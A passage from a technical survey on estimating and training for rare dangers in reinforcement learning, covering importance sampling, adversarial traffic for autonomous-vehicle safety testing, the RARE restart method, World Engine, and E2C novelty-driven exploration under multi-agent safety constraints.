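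The algorithm raised the probability to 0.155, so each link failed about every 54 days. Its estimate of the policy's value settled quickly, whereas the ordinary learner's estimate fluctuated widely and needed longer runs to reach the same value. Each episode covered ten years and required a routing calculation for every day, so the shorter runs saved considerable computing time.

The algorithm only evaluates a fixed policy, so it estimated the losses from link failures in the tree network but did not search for a network that could withstand them. It also needs the designer to supply the correct event rate. If brakes really fail on two trips in 1,000 and the designer enters one in 1,000, the estimated damage from failures is half what it should be. Frank and colleagues thought it possible to learn the rates from data but expected this to be difficult in practice.

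In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the scheme to learning a policy. Their agent decides which server should run a mobile user's service and where to keep a backup, and a server fails with probability 0.01. They applied the weights to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and proved that the algorithm converges to the best policy for the true failure rate.

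With nine servers, the learned value in one state was about −15 for a backup on a different server from the service, −75 for no backup and −81 for a backup on the same server. Learners that experienced failures only at their natural rate ended up with roughly random placements. Their total penalties were higher on average and much higher when a server failed, although their penalties for storing backups were lower.

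*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also covers policy learning, when the rare events come from variables that a simulator can set at the start of an episode. Both approaches still need the true distribution of the rare events, and in both, the agent's actions do not affect whether the events occur.

### Dangers that depend on other agents' choices

Brake failures fit this model, but the collision at the warehouse junction does not. Robot A can rule out a collision with robot B by waiting, so the probability of a collision depends on what A does. B's choice may also depend on A's earlier moves, for example if B has learned to advance whenever A slows down. If B is still learning, the probability that it advances also changes throughout training.

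One way to avoid this problem is to alter the other agents' choices instead of triggering the accident directly. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the uncertain parts of the environment, such as the moves of surrounding vehicles, as the actions of an opponent whose natural behaviour is known from the simulator.

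At the junction, say B naturally advances in 1% of meetings and the simulator raises this to 50%. Every meeting in which B advances then has a weight of 0.02. A's choices need no correction, because A follows the same policy in the simulation as in reality. If A advances in 20% of meetings, independently of B's choice, the robots collide in 10% of simulated meetings. The weighted estimate is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, which equals the true rate of 0.01 × 0.20.

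In Xu and colleagues' method, the opponent learns step by step which moves lead to failures. They tested a version of it in a small grid world where the opponent controlled a block of lava and the agent failed in about 4 of every 1,000 episodes. This version reached a stable and accurate estimate after 8,884 steps on average, while ordinary simulation needed 78,300.

This removes the need to know the event rate, but requires knowing how the other agents naturally behave. Researchers have to estimate human drivers' behaviour from recorded traffic, whereas for a team of robots the simulator can read the action probabilities directly from B's policy. During joint training, however, these probabilities change with every update, and so does the collision rate being estimated.

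Altering many agents at once creates another difficulty, because the agents' individual weights are multiplied together. If the simulator raises the chance of an unusual move from 1% to 50% for each of ten robots, a step on which all ten make that move has a weight of about $10^{-17}$.

### Background vehicles that learn when to be dangerous

The best-known application of this idea is in testing automated vehicles. Drivers in the United States have about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so showing that an automated vehicle is as safe takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving in ordinary traffic. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) shortened the process by training the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously at well-chosen moments.

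They first built a model of normal driving from recorded traffic. Every tenth of a second, a criticality measure, a rough estimate of the crash risk over roughly the next second, identifies the background vehicle that poses the greatest threat and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability that the vehicle carries out this manoeuvre, from 0.001 to 0.999. The remaining probability is split among the vehicle's other manoeuvres in their natural proportions, and all other background vehicles drive normally.

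The weight of a complete test is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$W(x) = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$, $u_k$ is the set of moves that the background vehicles make, $P$ is their natural probability and $q$ their altered one. A step with unaltered traffic contributes a factor of 1. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all tests that ended in a crash, divided by the number of tests.

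The network is trained to make this estimate as precise as possible. A crash has a large weight when the altered traffic produces it too rarely compared with its natural frequency, and a few such crashes can dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore penalised the network for each crash by an amount that grew with the crash's weight.

If the network generates its own training data, it can improve its score by avoiding some kinds of crash, because crashes that never occur bring no penalty. When Feng and colleagues tried this arrangement, their tests underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule, under which the most threatening vehicle attempted its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

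The training also had to overcome the curse of rarity. Dense learning does this by removing non-critical states from the data, much like the filtered estimate that Liu and Feng analysed. A state is non-critical if nothing the background vehicles do there changes the expected outcome, so removing it does not change the average training gradient. Dense learning also connects each critical state directly to the next, so the learning signal from a crash passes directly back to the critical states that led to it.

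They checked the effect on a simpler problem, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned a reward for every crash, without any weighting. Removing the non-critical states discarded 80.5% of the episodes and 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas the same algorithm made no progress on the complete data. In one crash, three vehicles boxed in the automated vehicle. One cut in ahead, another changed lanes from behind and a third accelerated.

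That crash required several vehicles to act together, as many multi-agent dangers do. The weighted tests alter only one vehicle at a time, so they still rarely produce dangers that need unusual moves from several vehicles at once. Feng and colleagues say extending the method to several vehicles is straightforward, but it would add more factors to the weight.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the altered traffic caused a crash in about one test in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in normal traffic. The average weight of a crash was therefore about 1/20,000. After weighting, the rates of different crash types and the distribution of crash speeds matched those in normal traffic within the precision of the experiment. The table below gives the number of tests needed to reduce the margin of error to 30% of the estimate.

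| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track, real vehicle | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real vehicle | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

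The reported speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times combines two kinds of experiment. On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. With the full traffic model, even the accelerated method would have taken around 10,000 laps, so Feng and colleagues used simpler driver models instead. The lower figure, about 1,000, better indicates the method's speed-up in realistic traffic.

Only the background vehicles learn. The automated vehicle keeps the same software throughout the test, so it is no safer at the end than at the beginning. Feng and colleagues suggested that the near misses their method generates could speed up vehicle training, but they left that to later work. Some of that work has used dense learning to train the automated vehicle itself.

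### Crash rates for a complete driving system

The same group has since turned the method into a proposed safety test that an outside body could run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presented the first version, and a two-part revision followed in October 2026.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, rate how critical each possible manoeuvre of a background vehicle is by multiplying the probability that a human driver would make it in that situation by the probability that it would lead to a crash. The simulator then raises the probability of critical manoeuvres for the most threatening vehicle. Outside testers cannot inspect the automated vehicle's software, so they calculate the crash probability using a model of a human driver instead. If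 the model is a poor substitute, the test needs more runs, but the weights keep the estimated crash rate unbiased as long as every kind of crash remains possible.

The model of normal traffic is a more serious source of error, because the weights correct the estimate only to the crash rate in that model. Recorded driving contains too few crashes to show how often people cause them. Liu and colleagues therefore add human error by making simulated drivers occasionally fail to notice one of their six nearest neighbours. They adjust the probabilities of different errors until the simulated crash types match official records.

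Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report a simulated human crash rate of 2.93 per million miles, compared with a recorded rate of 3.00 in Michigan. The rates agree partly because of that adjustment, so their agreement is weaker evidence of realism than an independent prediction would be.

In this traffic, the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed unexpected faults, such as the system stopping in certain roundabouts because it could not get through them. Its developers corrected this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Ordinary simulation would also quickly measure a rate of one crash every 330 miles. Importance sampling becomes far more useful once a vehicle approaches the human rate of one crash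 in about 330,000 miles.

Commercial systems are closer to that level. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a search for rare failures in a commercial truck's planning software. In ordinary simulation, the planner had a lower failure rate and milder collisions than a standard driver model. An adversary agent still learned noise patterns that made the truck collide with surrounding vehicles, but limited computing power restricted the search.

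### Weights that explode over long trajectories

Multiplying a ratio for every step can make the weights useless. For example, robot B might naturally advance into the junction with probability 0.01 at each step of a 20-step run, while the simulator raises this to 0.5 throughout. In 98% of natural runs, B would advance at most once, but the simulator would produce such a run only about once in 50,000 attempts.

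A typical simulated run has ten advances and a weight of about $10^{-14}$, while a run with none has a weight of about 860,000. The weighted average is still correct over infinitely many runs, but almost any batch of realistic size gives an estimate close to zero. If the simulator instead raises the rate only at the one step when both robots are at the edge, each run has a weight of 0.02 or 1.98. Feng and colleagues get the same benefit by altering only one vehicle at selected moments.

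*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) shows that finding many crashes doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of their probability. In one experiment, a simulated car followed another that braked suddenly, and crashed only if its obstacle detector failed many times in a row. Ten thousand ordinary simulations produced no crashes. Sampling from a simple proposal distribution produced 77 crashes in 100 runs and gave an estimated crash probability of about $3 \times 10^{-48}$, but with 1,000 runs the estimate rose to about $5 \times 10^{-44}$.

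Innes and Ramamoorthy also trained a proposal to produce crashes that were as natural as possible. It caused fewer crashes than the simple proposal, 52 in 100 runs, but its estimate of the crash probability was about $5 \times 10^{-15}$, more than $10^{28}$ times the larger of the simple proposal's estimates. The standard error of this estimate was about three quarters of the estimate itself, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

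Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two things a proposal has to achieve. If the event has true probability $\mu$ and probability $r$ under the proposal, the variance of an estimate from $N$ samples is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different ways in which the event can happen, and it is zero if the proposal amplifies them all equally. If an event has a true probability of 0.001 and the proposal raises it to 0.5, 100 samples give a relative error of 10% when $\chi^2 = 0$. When $\chi^2 = 1{,}000$, the same precision takes about 200,000 samples, twice as many as ordinary simulation.

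This unevenness is hard to detect from the samples. The proposal seldom generates the paths to danger with the largest weights, so a batch usually lacks them, and the remaining weights can look similar. A tester could then report a low and apparently precise crash rate because the simulator never produced the most natural kind of crash.

Yang and colleagues study this problem in language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight has a factor for every token. They adjust a copy of the model's parameters to make a chosen event more likely and penalise changes that favour a few routes to it. They tested the method on events with true probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ so that they could verify the answers. It was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. Precision was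 still modest. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events rarer than $10^{-7}$.

Several techniques limit the damage from extreme weights. Corso and colleagues describe defensive importance sampling, which mixes the natural distribution into the proposal. If natural or altered behaviour is chosen with equal probability at the start of each run, and the weights account for both possibilities, no run can have a weight above 2. However, half of the runs then contain hardly any dangerous events. If the choice is instead made afresh at every step, the limit of 2 applies to each step's ratio, and the product over 20 steps can still reach about a million. Corso and colleagues also combine several proposals, so that each can cover a different way of failing.

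While training the proposal, Innes and Ramamoorthy raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1 to reduce the gaps between weights. They use the full weights for the final estimate. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites evidence that weighting individual states by how often they occur can have much lower variance than multiplying ratios along a whole trajectory.

In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict the final proposal distribution to keep the estimate's variance finite. Without this restriction, the variance can be infinite even if the proposal covers the whole dangerous region. They add that finite variance alone does not make an estimate stable when the number of samples is fixed.

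Another method leaves the behaviour unchanged and chooses which runs to continue. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses this method without any training. In weighted ensemble sampling, a program runs many trajectories side by side, copies those that come closer to the event and merges some of the others. Copies split the original run's weight and merged runs combine theirs, so no ratios accumulate from step to step. The program needs a measure of how close each run is to the event, and it must be able to resume a run partway through.

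## Choosing which situations to practise

Trainers can also use a simulator that resumes runs partway through to change what an agent practises. Instead of starting every episode at the loading bay, they can start many with robots A and B a few steps from the junction. If the learner stores its past episodes, trainers can get a similar effect by having it train more often on episodes that passed through the junction. Both methods change only the mix of situations, so the brakes fail as often as before and the other robots behave as before. Importance sampling weights its results to undo the change it makes, but trainers who choose situations usually leave the new mix uncorrected because they want the agent to practise some situations more.

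### When the altered mix distorts learning

If episodes start in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$, the overall value of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,V^{\pi}(s).$$

Changing the starting probabilities $\mu$ changes how much each state counts, but not $V^{\pi}(s)$, the value from state $s$ onwards. A policy that acts as well as possible from every state is therefore best under any $\mu$. If an agent observes the full state and can learn the best action in each state separately, extra practice at the junction makes its estimates there more accurate without introducing bias.

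Most practical learners use neural networks, which share parameters across many states. A change that helps a robot at junctions can therefore make it worse in corridors, and a training mix with many junctions will favour that change.

If an agent observes only part of the state, the altered mix can also make it too cautious, as the unweighted brake failures did. Suppose another robot is behind a blind corner 2% of the time, too rarely for stopping to be worthwhile. A cannot tell these corners from the empty ones, so if half of the training episodes start with a robot there, it learns to stop at all of them.

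A constraint threshold also applies to a particular mix of starting situations. If half of the episodes start with both robots at the edge, and 4% of those end in a collision, the measured collision rate is at least 2%. Under a threshold of 1%, the penalty multiplier then keeps rising, even if the robots hardly ever meet in normal operation. Trainers can avoid this by counting collisions only in episodes with normal starts, but few of those episodes contain any.

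Selecting recorded episodes by their outcome can also distort A's estimate of risk. Suppose A has advanced in 1,000 meetings, and B also advanced in 100 of them, causing a collision each time. If half of the training examples come from those 100 collisions, A's estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 50%. Training more often on all 1,000 meetings, including the harmless ones, leaves the estimate at 10%.

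Prioritised replay is a standard technique that trains more often on the steps whose results the network predicted worst. It therefore selects partly by outcome, but it can still help. *Multi-Head Attention Deep Q-Network with Prioritized Experience Replay for UAV Path Planning* reports that drones trained with it had a collision rate of 3%, counting collisions between drones, against 10% for basic deep Q-learning. The better system also used a different network, so the replay may account for only part of the gain.

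### Restarting where there is most to gain

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced RARE, a method that chooses situations by how much the agent could still improve in them. They call this risk-confronting exploration because the agent trains most where its safety is currently poor.

Training alternates between learning and evaluation. During learning, each episode starts either from one of the task's original starting states or from an archive of states the agent has visited. The program restores an archived state if the simulator allows it. Otherwise, a separate policy steers the agent back to that state. The agent then acts and learns as usual, and the program archives states from the episode that look informative, either because they are unfamiliar or because the network's value estimates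 change from one step to the next by more than the reward explains.

At regular intervals, the program reduces the archive to a fixed size, favouring states that differ from one another. It then runs the current policy many times from every remaining state and from every original starting state. This gives an estimate $E_{\pi}(s)$ of how well the policy does from each, for example the probability that it reaches the goal without crashing. The regret of a state is the gap between the best achievable performance and the current one. Since nobody knows the best achievable performance, the program substitutes the best result it has recorded so far:

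$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_{\pi}(s).$$

Here $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the highest value from earlier evaluations of nearby states, or 1 if the program has evaluated none. If robot A now gets through the junction in 60% of runs from one state, but once got through in 90% from a similar state, the estimated regret is 0.3. If its best earlier rate was 20% and its current rate is also 20%, the estimated regret is zero.

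RARE has two versions. In one, episodes start more often from states with high regret. In the other, half of the episodes start from the original states and half from the archive, and regret determines how often the agent trains on the recorded steps. A step's priority depends on where its episode began, not how it ended, so this version does not favour unlucky outcomes.

Both versions also give the agent more practice at its original task if it starts to forget it. They multiply the priority of each original starting state by $1-\psi$ and that of each archived state by $\psi$, where $\psi$ is the agent's average performance from the original states, kept between 0.2 and 0.8.

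Regret is meant to focus training on solvable scenarios, which are dangerous situations that the agent could escape unharmed with the right behaviour. However, the regret estimate cannot distinguish unsolvable situations from those the agent has not solved yet. A new region starts with high regret because the program initially treats perfect performance as possible there. If the agent makes no progress, its best result equals its current one and the estimate falls to zero. A minimum priority ensures that training still uses such states occasionally.

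Gros and colleagues compared RARE with deep Q-learning, deep Q-learning with prioritised replay, and Go-Explore, which also restarts from stored states but favours those it has visited least often. In their first task, Racetrack, a car on a grid must reach a finishing line without hitting a wall. Its attempts to accelerate or brake fail between a quarter and a half of the time, depending on the map. On their example map, the car reached the line with probability 0.50 after training with deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE. The methods performed about equally on the simplest of the three test maps, and both versions of RARE did best on the other two.

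In the second task, the agent had to open a door and reach a goal among randomly moving obstacles, in a grid world with about 30 billion states. Neither form of deep Q-learning ever found the goal. Go-Explore found it, but RARE reached it more reliably. The reported averages exclude any agent that never reached the goal in training, so they overstate how well a method does on a typical attempt.

Gros and colleagues also tested the regret estimate itself on a map where narrow passages limit how often even the best driver can succeed from the bottom cells. When they prioritised states by poor performance alone, the agent spent too much of its training in those cells. With the regret estimate, it practised there enough to find a way through and then moved on, and it reached the goal more often overall. Go-Explore covered most of the map evenly but never solved the narrow alley.

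The evaluations require many simulated runs. During training on Racetrack, Gros and colleagues required the estimated success rate to be within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence, which takes about 400 runs per state when the rate is near one half. A single evaluation of the largest archive, 292 states, could therefore need more simulated episodes than the 100,000 that the agent trained on. When simulation uses most of the compute, comparing methods at an equal number of training episodes favours those that rely on these evaluations.

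The advantage is also less consistent in tasks with continuous movement. Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, combined RARE with two widely used algorithms and tested it on simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that gives rewards throughout an episode. In a task where the robots moved in a circle, RARE often raised the probability of surviving an episode or made results less variable. The size of the gain depended on the robot, the difficulty of the task, the reward and how well the original algorithm did. Results on a second task, reaching a goal, were preliminary.

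### Near misses and the seesaw problem

Trainers who cannot restore arbitrary states can still get more from the dangerous situations they have recorded by including those that ended safely. According to *Simulating the Unseen*, a large American study of everyday driving recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. The paper proposes adding a near miss to the training data whenever a model estimates that its probability of a crash was above some threshold. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan says in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* that near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing of automated vehicles. Such ratios depend heavily on how a near miss is defined, since a lower threshold includes more events, most of them less dangerous.

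Unlike a crash, a near miss can contain an action that worked. But the agent may also have survived by luck, as when A advances and B happens to wait. An agent that copied everything it survived would learn to take such chances. Using crashes and near misses in their natural proportions avoids this. From the 900 harmless meetings and 100 collisions described earlier, A learns that advancing is not always fatal but is not safe either.

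Feng and colleagues left the training of vehicles to later work. Researchers from Michigan and Tsinghua University have since trained a driving algorithm on near misses as well as crashes, in a study published in *Nature Communications* (2026). A code release from the Michigan group, *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), appears to belong to the same project.

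The study addresses what Liu calls the seesaw problem. Developers find a failure and train the vehicle on variations of it, but later another side of the same problem or a new one appears. According to Michigan Engineering, developers can then either design a new neural network, which is slow and expensive, or change the training data, where the usual instinct is to add more crashes.

In the warehouse example, if robot A trains only on its collisions with B, it may learn to back up whenever B appears, and then hit C, which is following close behind. Recorded near misses would include meetings in which A waited at the edge and no robots collided. Training on those as well would give A evidence that waiting works, and less reason to back up.

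The university reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance, based on tests at Mcity, its test track for automated vehicles. A picture caption in the same statement reads "up to 90%". The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, a summary from one of the study's funders, repeats the figure. Neither source defines safety performance or names the baseline. The figure could refer to crashes per mile, failures in a set of difficult scenarios or some combined score, and the baseline could be the vehicle before this training or one trained only on crashes.

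If the figure did mean 90% fewer crashes, its importance would depend on the baseline. The same reduction would still leave Autoware.Universe crashing around 100 times as often as human drivers in simulation, but it would be a very large gain for a vehicle that already matched human drivers.

### Rebuilding recorded scenes for practice

*World Engine* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a driving system that works directly from camera images. Li, Chen and colleagues first train the system to imitate recorded human driving. They then run it through each recorded scene in a simple simulator, where the surrounding traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording. If the system hits something or leaves the road, they add the scene to the practice set.

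The human driver got through each of these scenes, so an escape was possible in all of them. Li and colleagues rebuild the scenes as realistic three-dimensional simulations that can show what the cameras would see from a new position. A second model then generates other ways the traffic could have moved. It can push vehicles towards near-collisions, as adversarial scenario generation does, and can turn one scene into hundreds. No human driver has got through the altered scenes, so an escape may not be possible in all of them.

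The system practises in these simulations and keeps mainly the moments in which it fails or nearly fails. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\left[R(\tau) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o_t)\bigr)\right], \qquad p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{real}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{sim}}.$$

The reward $R(\tau)$ for a run $\tau$ covers safety, progress and comfort. The KL term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities move from those of the original system, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, given the camera images $o_t$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The share of training data that is simulated is $\alpha$. The penalty and the recorded driving both help preserve ordinary driving skill while the system practises rare situations, much as the factor $\psi$ does in RARE, but neither corrects the estimates for the changed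 mix.

On nuPlan, a public collection of driving records, the search found 5,340 scenes in which a system trained on about 50,000 scenes failed. Li and colleagues turned them into 31,508 frames of practice data. They tested the result on 288 difficult four-second scenes from separate recordings, where practice on rare scenes helped more than practice on common ones. Letting the system drive in the simulation worked better than showing it replays. Generated traffic raised the average driving score from 0.673 to 0.701.

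They estimate that the whole procedure improved driving in rare scenes as much as recording 14 times more data would have. Their largest dataset had only about twice as many scenes as the original, so the estimate is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The test scenes also came from situations where baseline systems tend to fail. This favours any changed system over the baseline, since the test may omit scenes where the changed system newly fails. Scores on common scenes held up, which is some evidence that fixing some failures did not cause others.

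The larger test used a commercial system from Huawei, trained on 80,000 hours of driving. About one in six clips in the second round of training came from the generated scenes. Across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, the collision rate was up to 45.5% lower than before this practice. The new version also drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a driver having to take over. That distance is too short to establish much about safety, because a system that required a takeover every 70 km on average would have about a 6% chance of driving 200 km without one.

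*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from July 2026, describes this kind of training as being at an early stage. A central open problem, according to the survey, is how to design rewards and exploration together so that groups of attempts remain informative. Most current methods compare several attempts at the same situation and reinforce the better ones, so the system learns very little if all the attempts succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, that happens less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 50%, but 92% of the time at 99%. Scenes that were useful early in training therefore stop being useful as the system improves, and trainers have to find new ones.

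### Dangers that appear only once the agents are competent

With several learners, improvement can also turn rare dangers into common ones. Suppose the warehouse robots can build up speed, and a robot at top speed needs two steps to stop. The robots sense each other only at the edge of the junction, so two that arrive at top speed cannot stop in time. Beginners hesitate so much that each arrives at top speed in only 1% of meetings. If their speeds are independent, both do in one meeting in 10,000. Once they have learned to deliver quickly, each arrives at top speed in 60% of meetings, and both do in 36%.

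RARE can restore only states that the agent has visited, so an archive from the robots' early training would almost certainly contain no such meeting. Restoring one would not help much, because the collision is unavoidable by then and the robots have to learn to brake earlier, in the corridor.

An old archive can still lead the robots back to the corridor. It stores their positions and speeds but not their policies, so running the current policies from an old state can produce new behaviour. Suppose the archive contains a harmless state with both robots several steps from the junction. Early in training, the robots got through the junction from this state in 95% of runs, but now that they move faster, they succeed in only 70%. The estimated regret rises to 0.25, so training returns to the corridor, where braking can still prevent the collision.

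Several things could prevent this. With the tolerance of 0.05 that Gros and colleagues used during training on Racetrack, a new danger that caused collisions in 1% of runs would be too small to distinguish from estimation error. The earlier 95% may also be unachievable now that the other robot is faster. The calculated regret would then be too high, and training would keep returning to a state where little improvement is possible. The archive also has to contain a suitable state. The largest Racetrack map has up to 299,008 states for one car, and the archive holds about one in a thousand of them. Two cars would have about 89 billion joint states, and an archive of the same size would hold one in 300 million.

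Re-evaluation also fails if the competent agents never meet during training. If A trains beside a slow version of B and first meets a fast one after deployment, no run from any archived state will reveal the problem. *World Engine* has a similar gap. It searches for failures among recorded human drivers, so repeating the search will never produce an encounter between two cars that both run the new system. Li and colleagues could have the system drive the surrounding cars as well, and repeat the search after each round of training.

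Neither group tested such a case. Gros and colleagues trained one agent at a time among walls and randomly moving obstacles, and Li and colleagues trained one vehicle among others that did not learn. Designers who already suspect a particular danger can set up the starting state themselves, for instance by placing both robots in their corridors at top speed.

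## Rewarding teams for novelty under safety limits

Designers can set up a starting state only for a danger they already suspect. To look for other dangers, they can give agents a novelty bonus, extra reward for reaching observations they have rarely seen. The bonus can conflict with a safety limit, because agents that are still learning are likely to have accidents in unfamiliar situations.

### When standing still satisfies the constraint

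Suppose robots A and B start training by moving at random. A delivery takes a long run of correct moves, so at first they almost never earn the shared reward. Collisions raise the penalty multiplier, and the robots learn to wait in their corridors. The measured cost drops to zero, and then the multiplier does too, but the robots keep waiting because they have experienced so few deliveries that moving still looks no better.

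Aydeniz and colleagues found that, in two simulated games with a limit on collisions, agents trained with existing methods explored too little early on, learned to stand still and failed at the task. In one game, three agents had to reach a landmark while an opponent tried to push them away. In the other, they had to catch a faster opponent.

### Random actions and varied situations

A common way to keep agents exploring is to reward policy entropy, which measures how random an agent's choice of action is:

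$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

For a robot with three moves, the policy's entropy ranges from 0, if it always makes the same move, to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, if it picks all three equally often. Hao and colleagues warn that the extra entropy term can pull the policy away from its original objective, and mention gradually reducing the term during training as one solution.

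Randomness is especially risky where one wrong move causes harm. Suppose the robots have learned that A should wait while B goes first, but the entropy reward keeps A advancing 10% of the time. If B advances 90% of the time, they collide in 9% of meetings. With one meeting per episode, this is above a threshold of 0.01, so the multiplier keeps rising even though the robots have already found the right behaviour.

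Observation entropy measures how varied an agent's experience is. It uses the same formula as policy entropy, with the share of time spent on each observation in place of the probability of each action. A robot that alternates at random between advancing and backing up has high policy entropy but sees little of the warehouse. A robot that follows a fixed route through every aisle has zero policy entropy but much higher observation entropy than the first robot.

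### How E2C works

Aydeniz and colleagues built their method, entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning (E2C), around observation entropy. It extends MAPPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change an agent's policy. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents act for an episode, each using its own policy and observations.
2. The algorithm calculates a novelty bonus for each agent's observations.
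3. It updates the penalty multiplier.
4. It estimates how much better or worse than average the agents' actions were, once for reward and once for cost.
5. It updates the policies using both estimates, with the multiplier as the weight on cost, and then updates its predictions of future reward and cost.

The bonus has two versions:

$$b_{\text{count}}(o) = \frac{1}{n(o)}, \qquad b_{\text{near}}(o) = \log\bigl(D_k(o) + 1\bigr).$$

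Here $n(o)$ is the number of times the agent has seen observation $o$ in the current episode, including this time, and $D_k(o)$ is the distance from $o$ to the $k$-th closest of the agent's earlier observations in that episode. Counting works when observations fall into a few categories. With many continuous measurements, exact repeats are rare, so distance is more useful.

For example, let A observe two numbers: its position in metres and whether another robot is at the edge of the junction (1 for yes, 0 for no). The edge is at 3 metres. So far in this episode A has observed (0, 0) once, (1, 0) once and (2, 0) three times. With $k = 2$, its next observation earns the following bonus:

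| Next observation | Count-based bonus | Nearest-neighbour bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A waits at 2 metres: (2, 0) | 1/4 = 0.25 | log(0 + 1) = 0 |
| A reaches the edge, no other robot there: (3, 0) | 1 | log(1 + 1) = 0.69 |
| A reaches the edge, B is there too: (3, 1) | 1 | log(1.41 + 1) = 0.88 |

Both versions reward A for moving on. The count-based bonus is the same whether or not B is at the edge. The nearest-neighbour bonus is higher with B there, but only because one more number in the observation has changed. If the sensor recorded another robot as 4 instead of 1, the bonus would be 1.63. The incentive to meet B therefore depends on how the designer scales the observations, not on how dangerous the meeting is.

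The memory covers only one episode, so the bonus for meeting B is available again in the next. With a bonus based on visit counts from all of training, a familiar danger stops attracting the agent, whereas E2C's bonus can bring the robots back to it repeatedly. The disadvantage is that E2C's bonus also keeps rewarding variety for its own sake after the robots have learned their task.

Aydeniz and colleagues use the bonus differently across tasks. In target-finding tasks, they multiply it by the target's value, so sighting a more valuable target counts for more. In simulated locomotion, they add 0.3 times the bonus to the task reward. In the small games, they found the bonus sufficient on its own.

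E2C can use individual or team constraints. Under individual constraints, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its future cost from local information. Under a team constraint, all agents share one multiplier and one cost estimate based on all their observations and actions. The shared estimate uses better information about dangers that involve several agents, but its input grows with the number of agents.

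For team constraints, Aydeniz and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the cost after an update:

$$J_C(\bar\pi) \le J_C(\pi) + L(\bar\pi^i) + \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_{h} \mathrm{KL}_{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h).$$

The term $L$ is the change in cost predicted from agent $i$'s new policy $\bar\pi^i$. $A_{\max}$ is the largest amount by which any joint action changes the expected cost, and the sum is the total distance that all the agents' policies have moved. The limit is loose in practice. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the fraction equals 360 times $A_{\max}$. If each of ten agents changes its policy by 0.001 on this measure, the last term still allows the cost to rise by 3.6 times $A_{\max}$. E2C itself uses a simpler approximation that lacks the guarantee.

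Once the cost has stayed low enough for the multiplier to shrink, the penalty fades and the novelty bonus again influences where the agents go. At the junction, the waiting robots could then leave their corridors again, because each new position earns a bonus even if no parcel arrives.

### Tests with rovers, games and simulated bodies

Aydeniz and colleagues ran every method ten times on each task. In the rover tests, teams search an area for points of interest, and a point counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it at once. The team receives its reward at the end of the episode. The table compares E2C with the baseline in each test. "Constrained MAPPO" has a cost limit but no novelty bonus.

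| Test | Learning team | Unsafe event | Threshold | E2C compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers, against unconstrained MAPPO | 6, 8 or 10 | Collision | 20 to 75 for the team | Similar reward, about half the cost |
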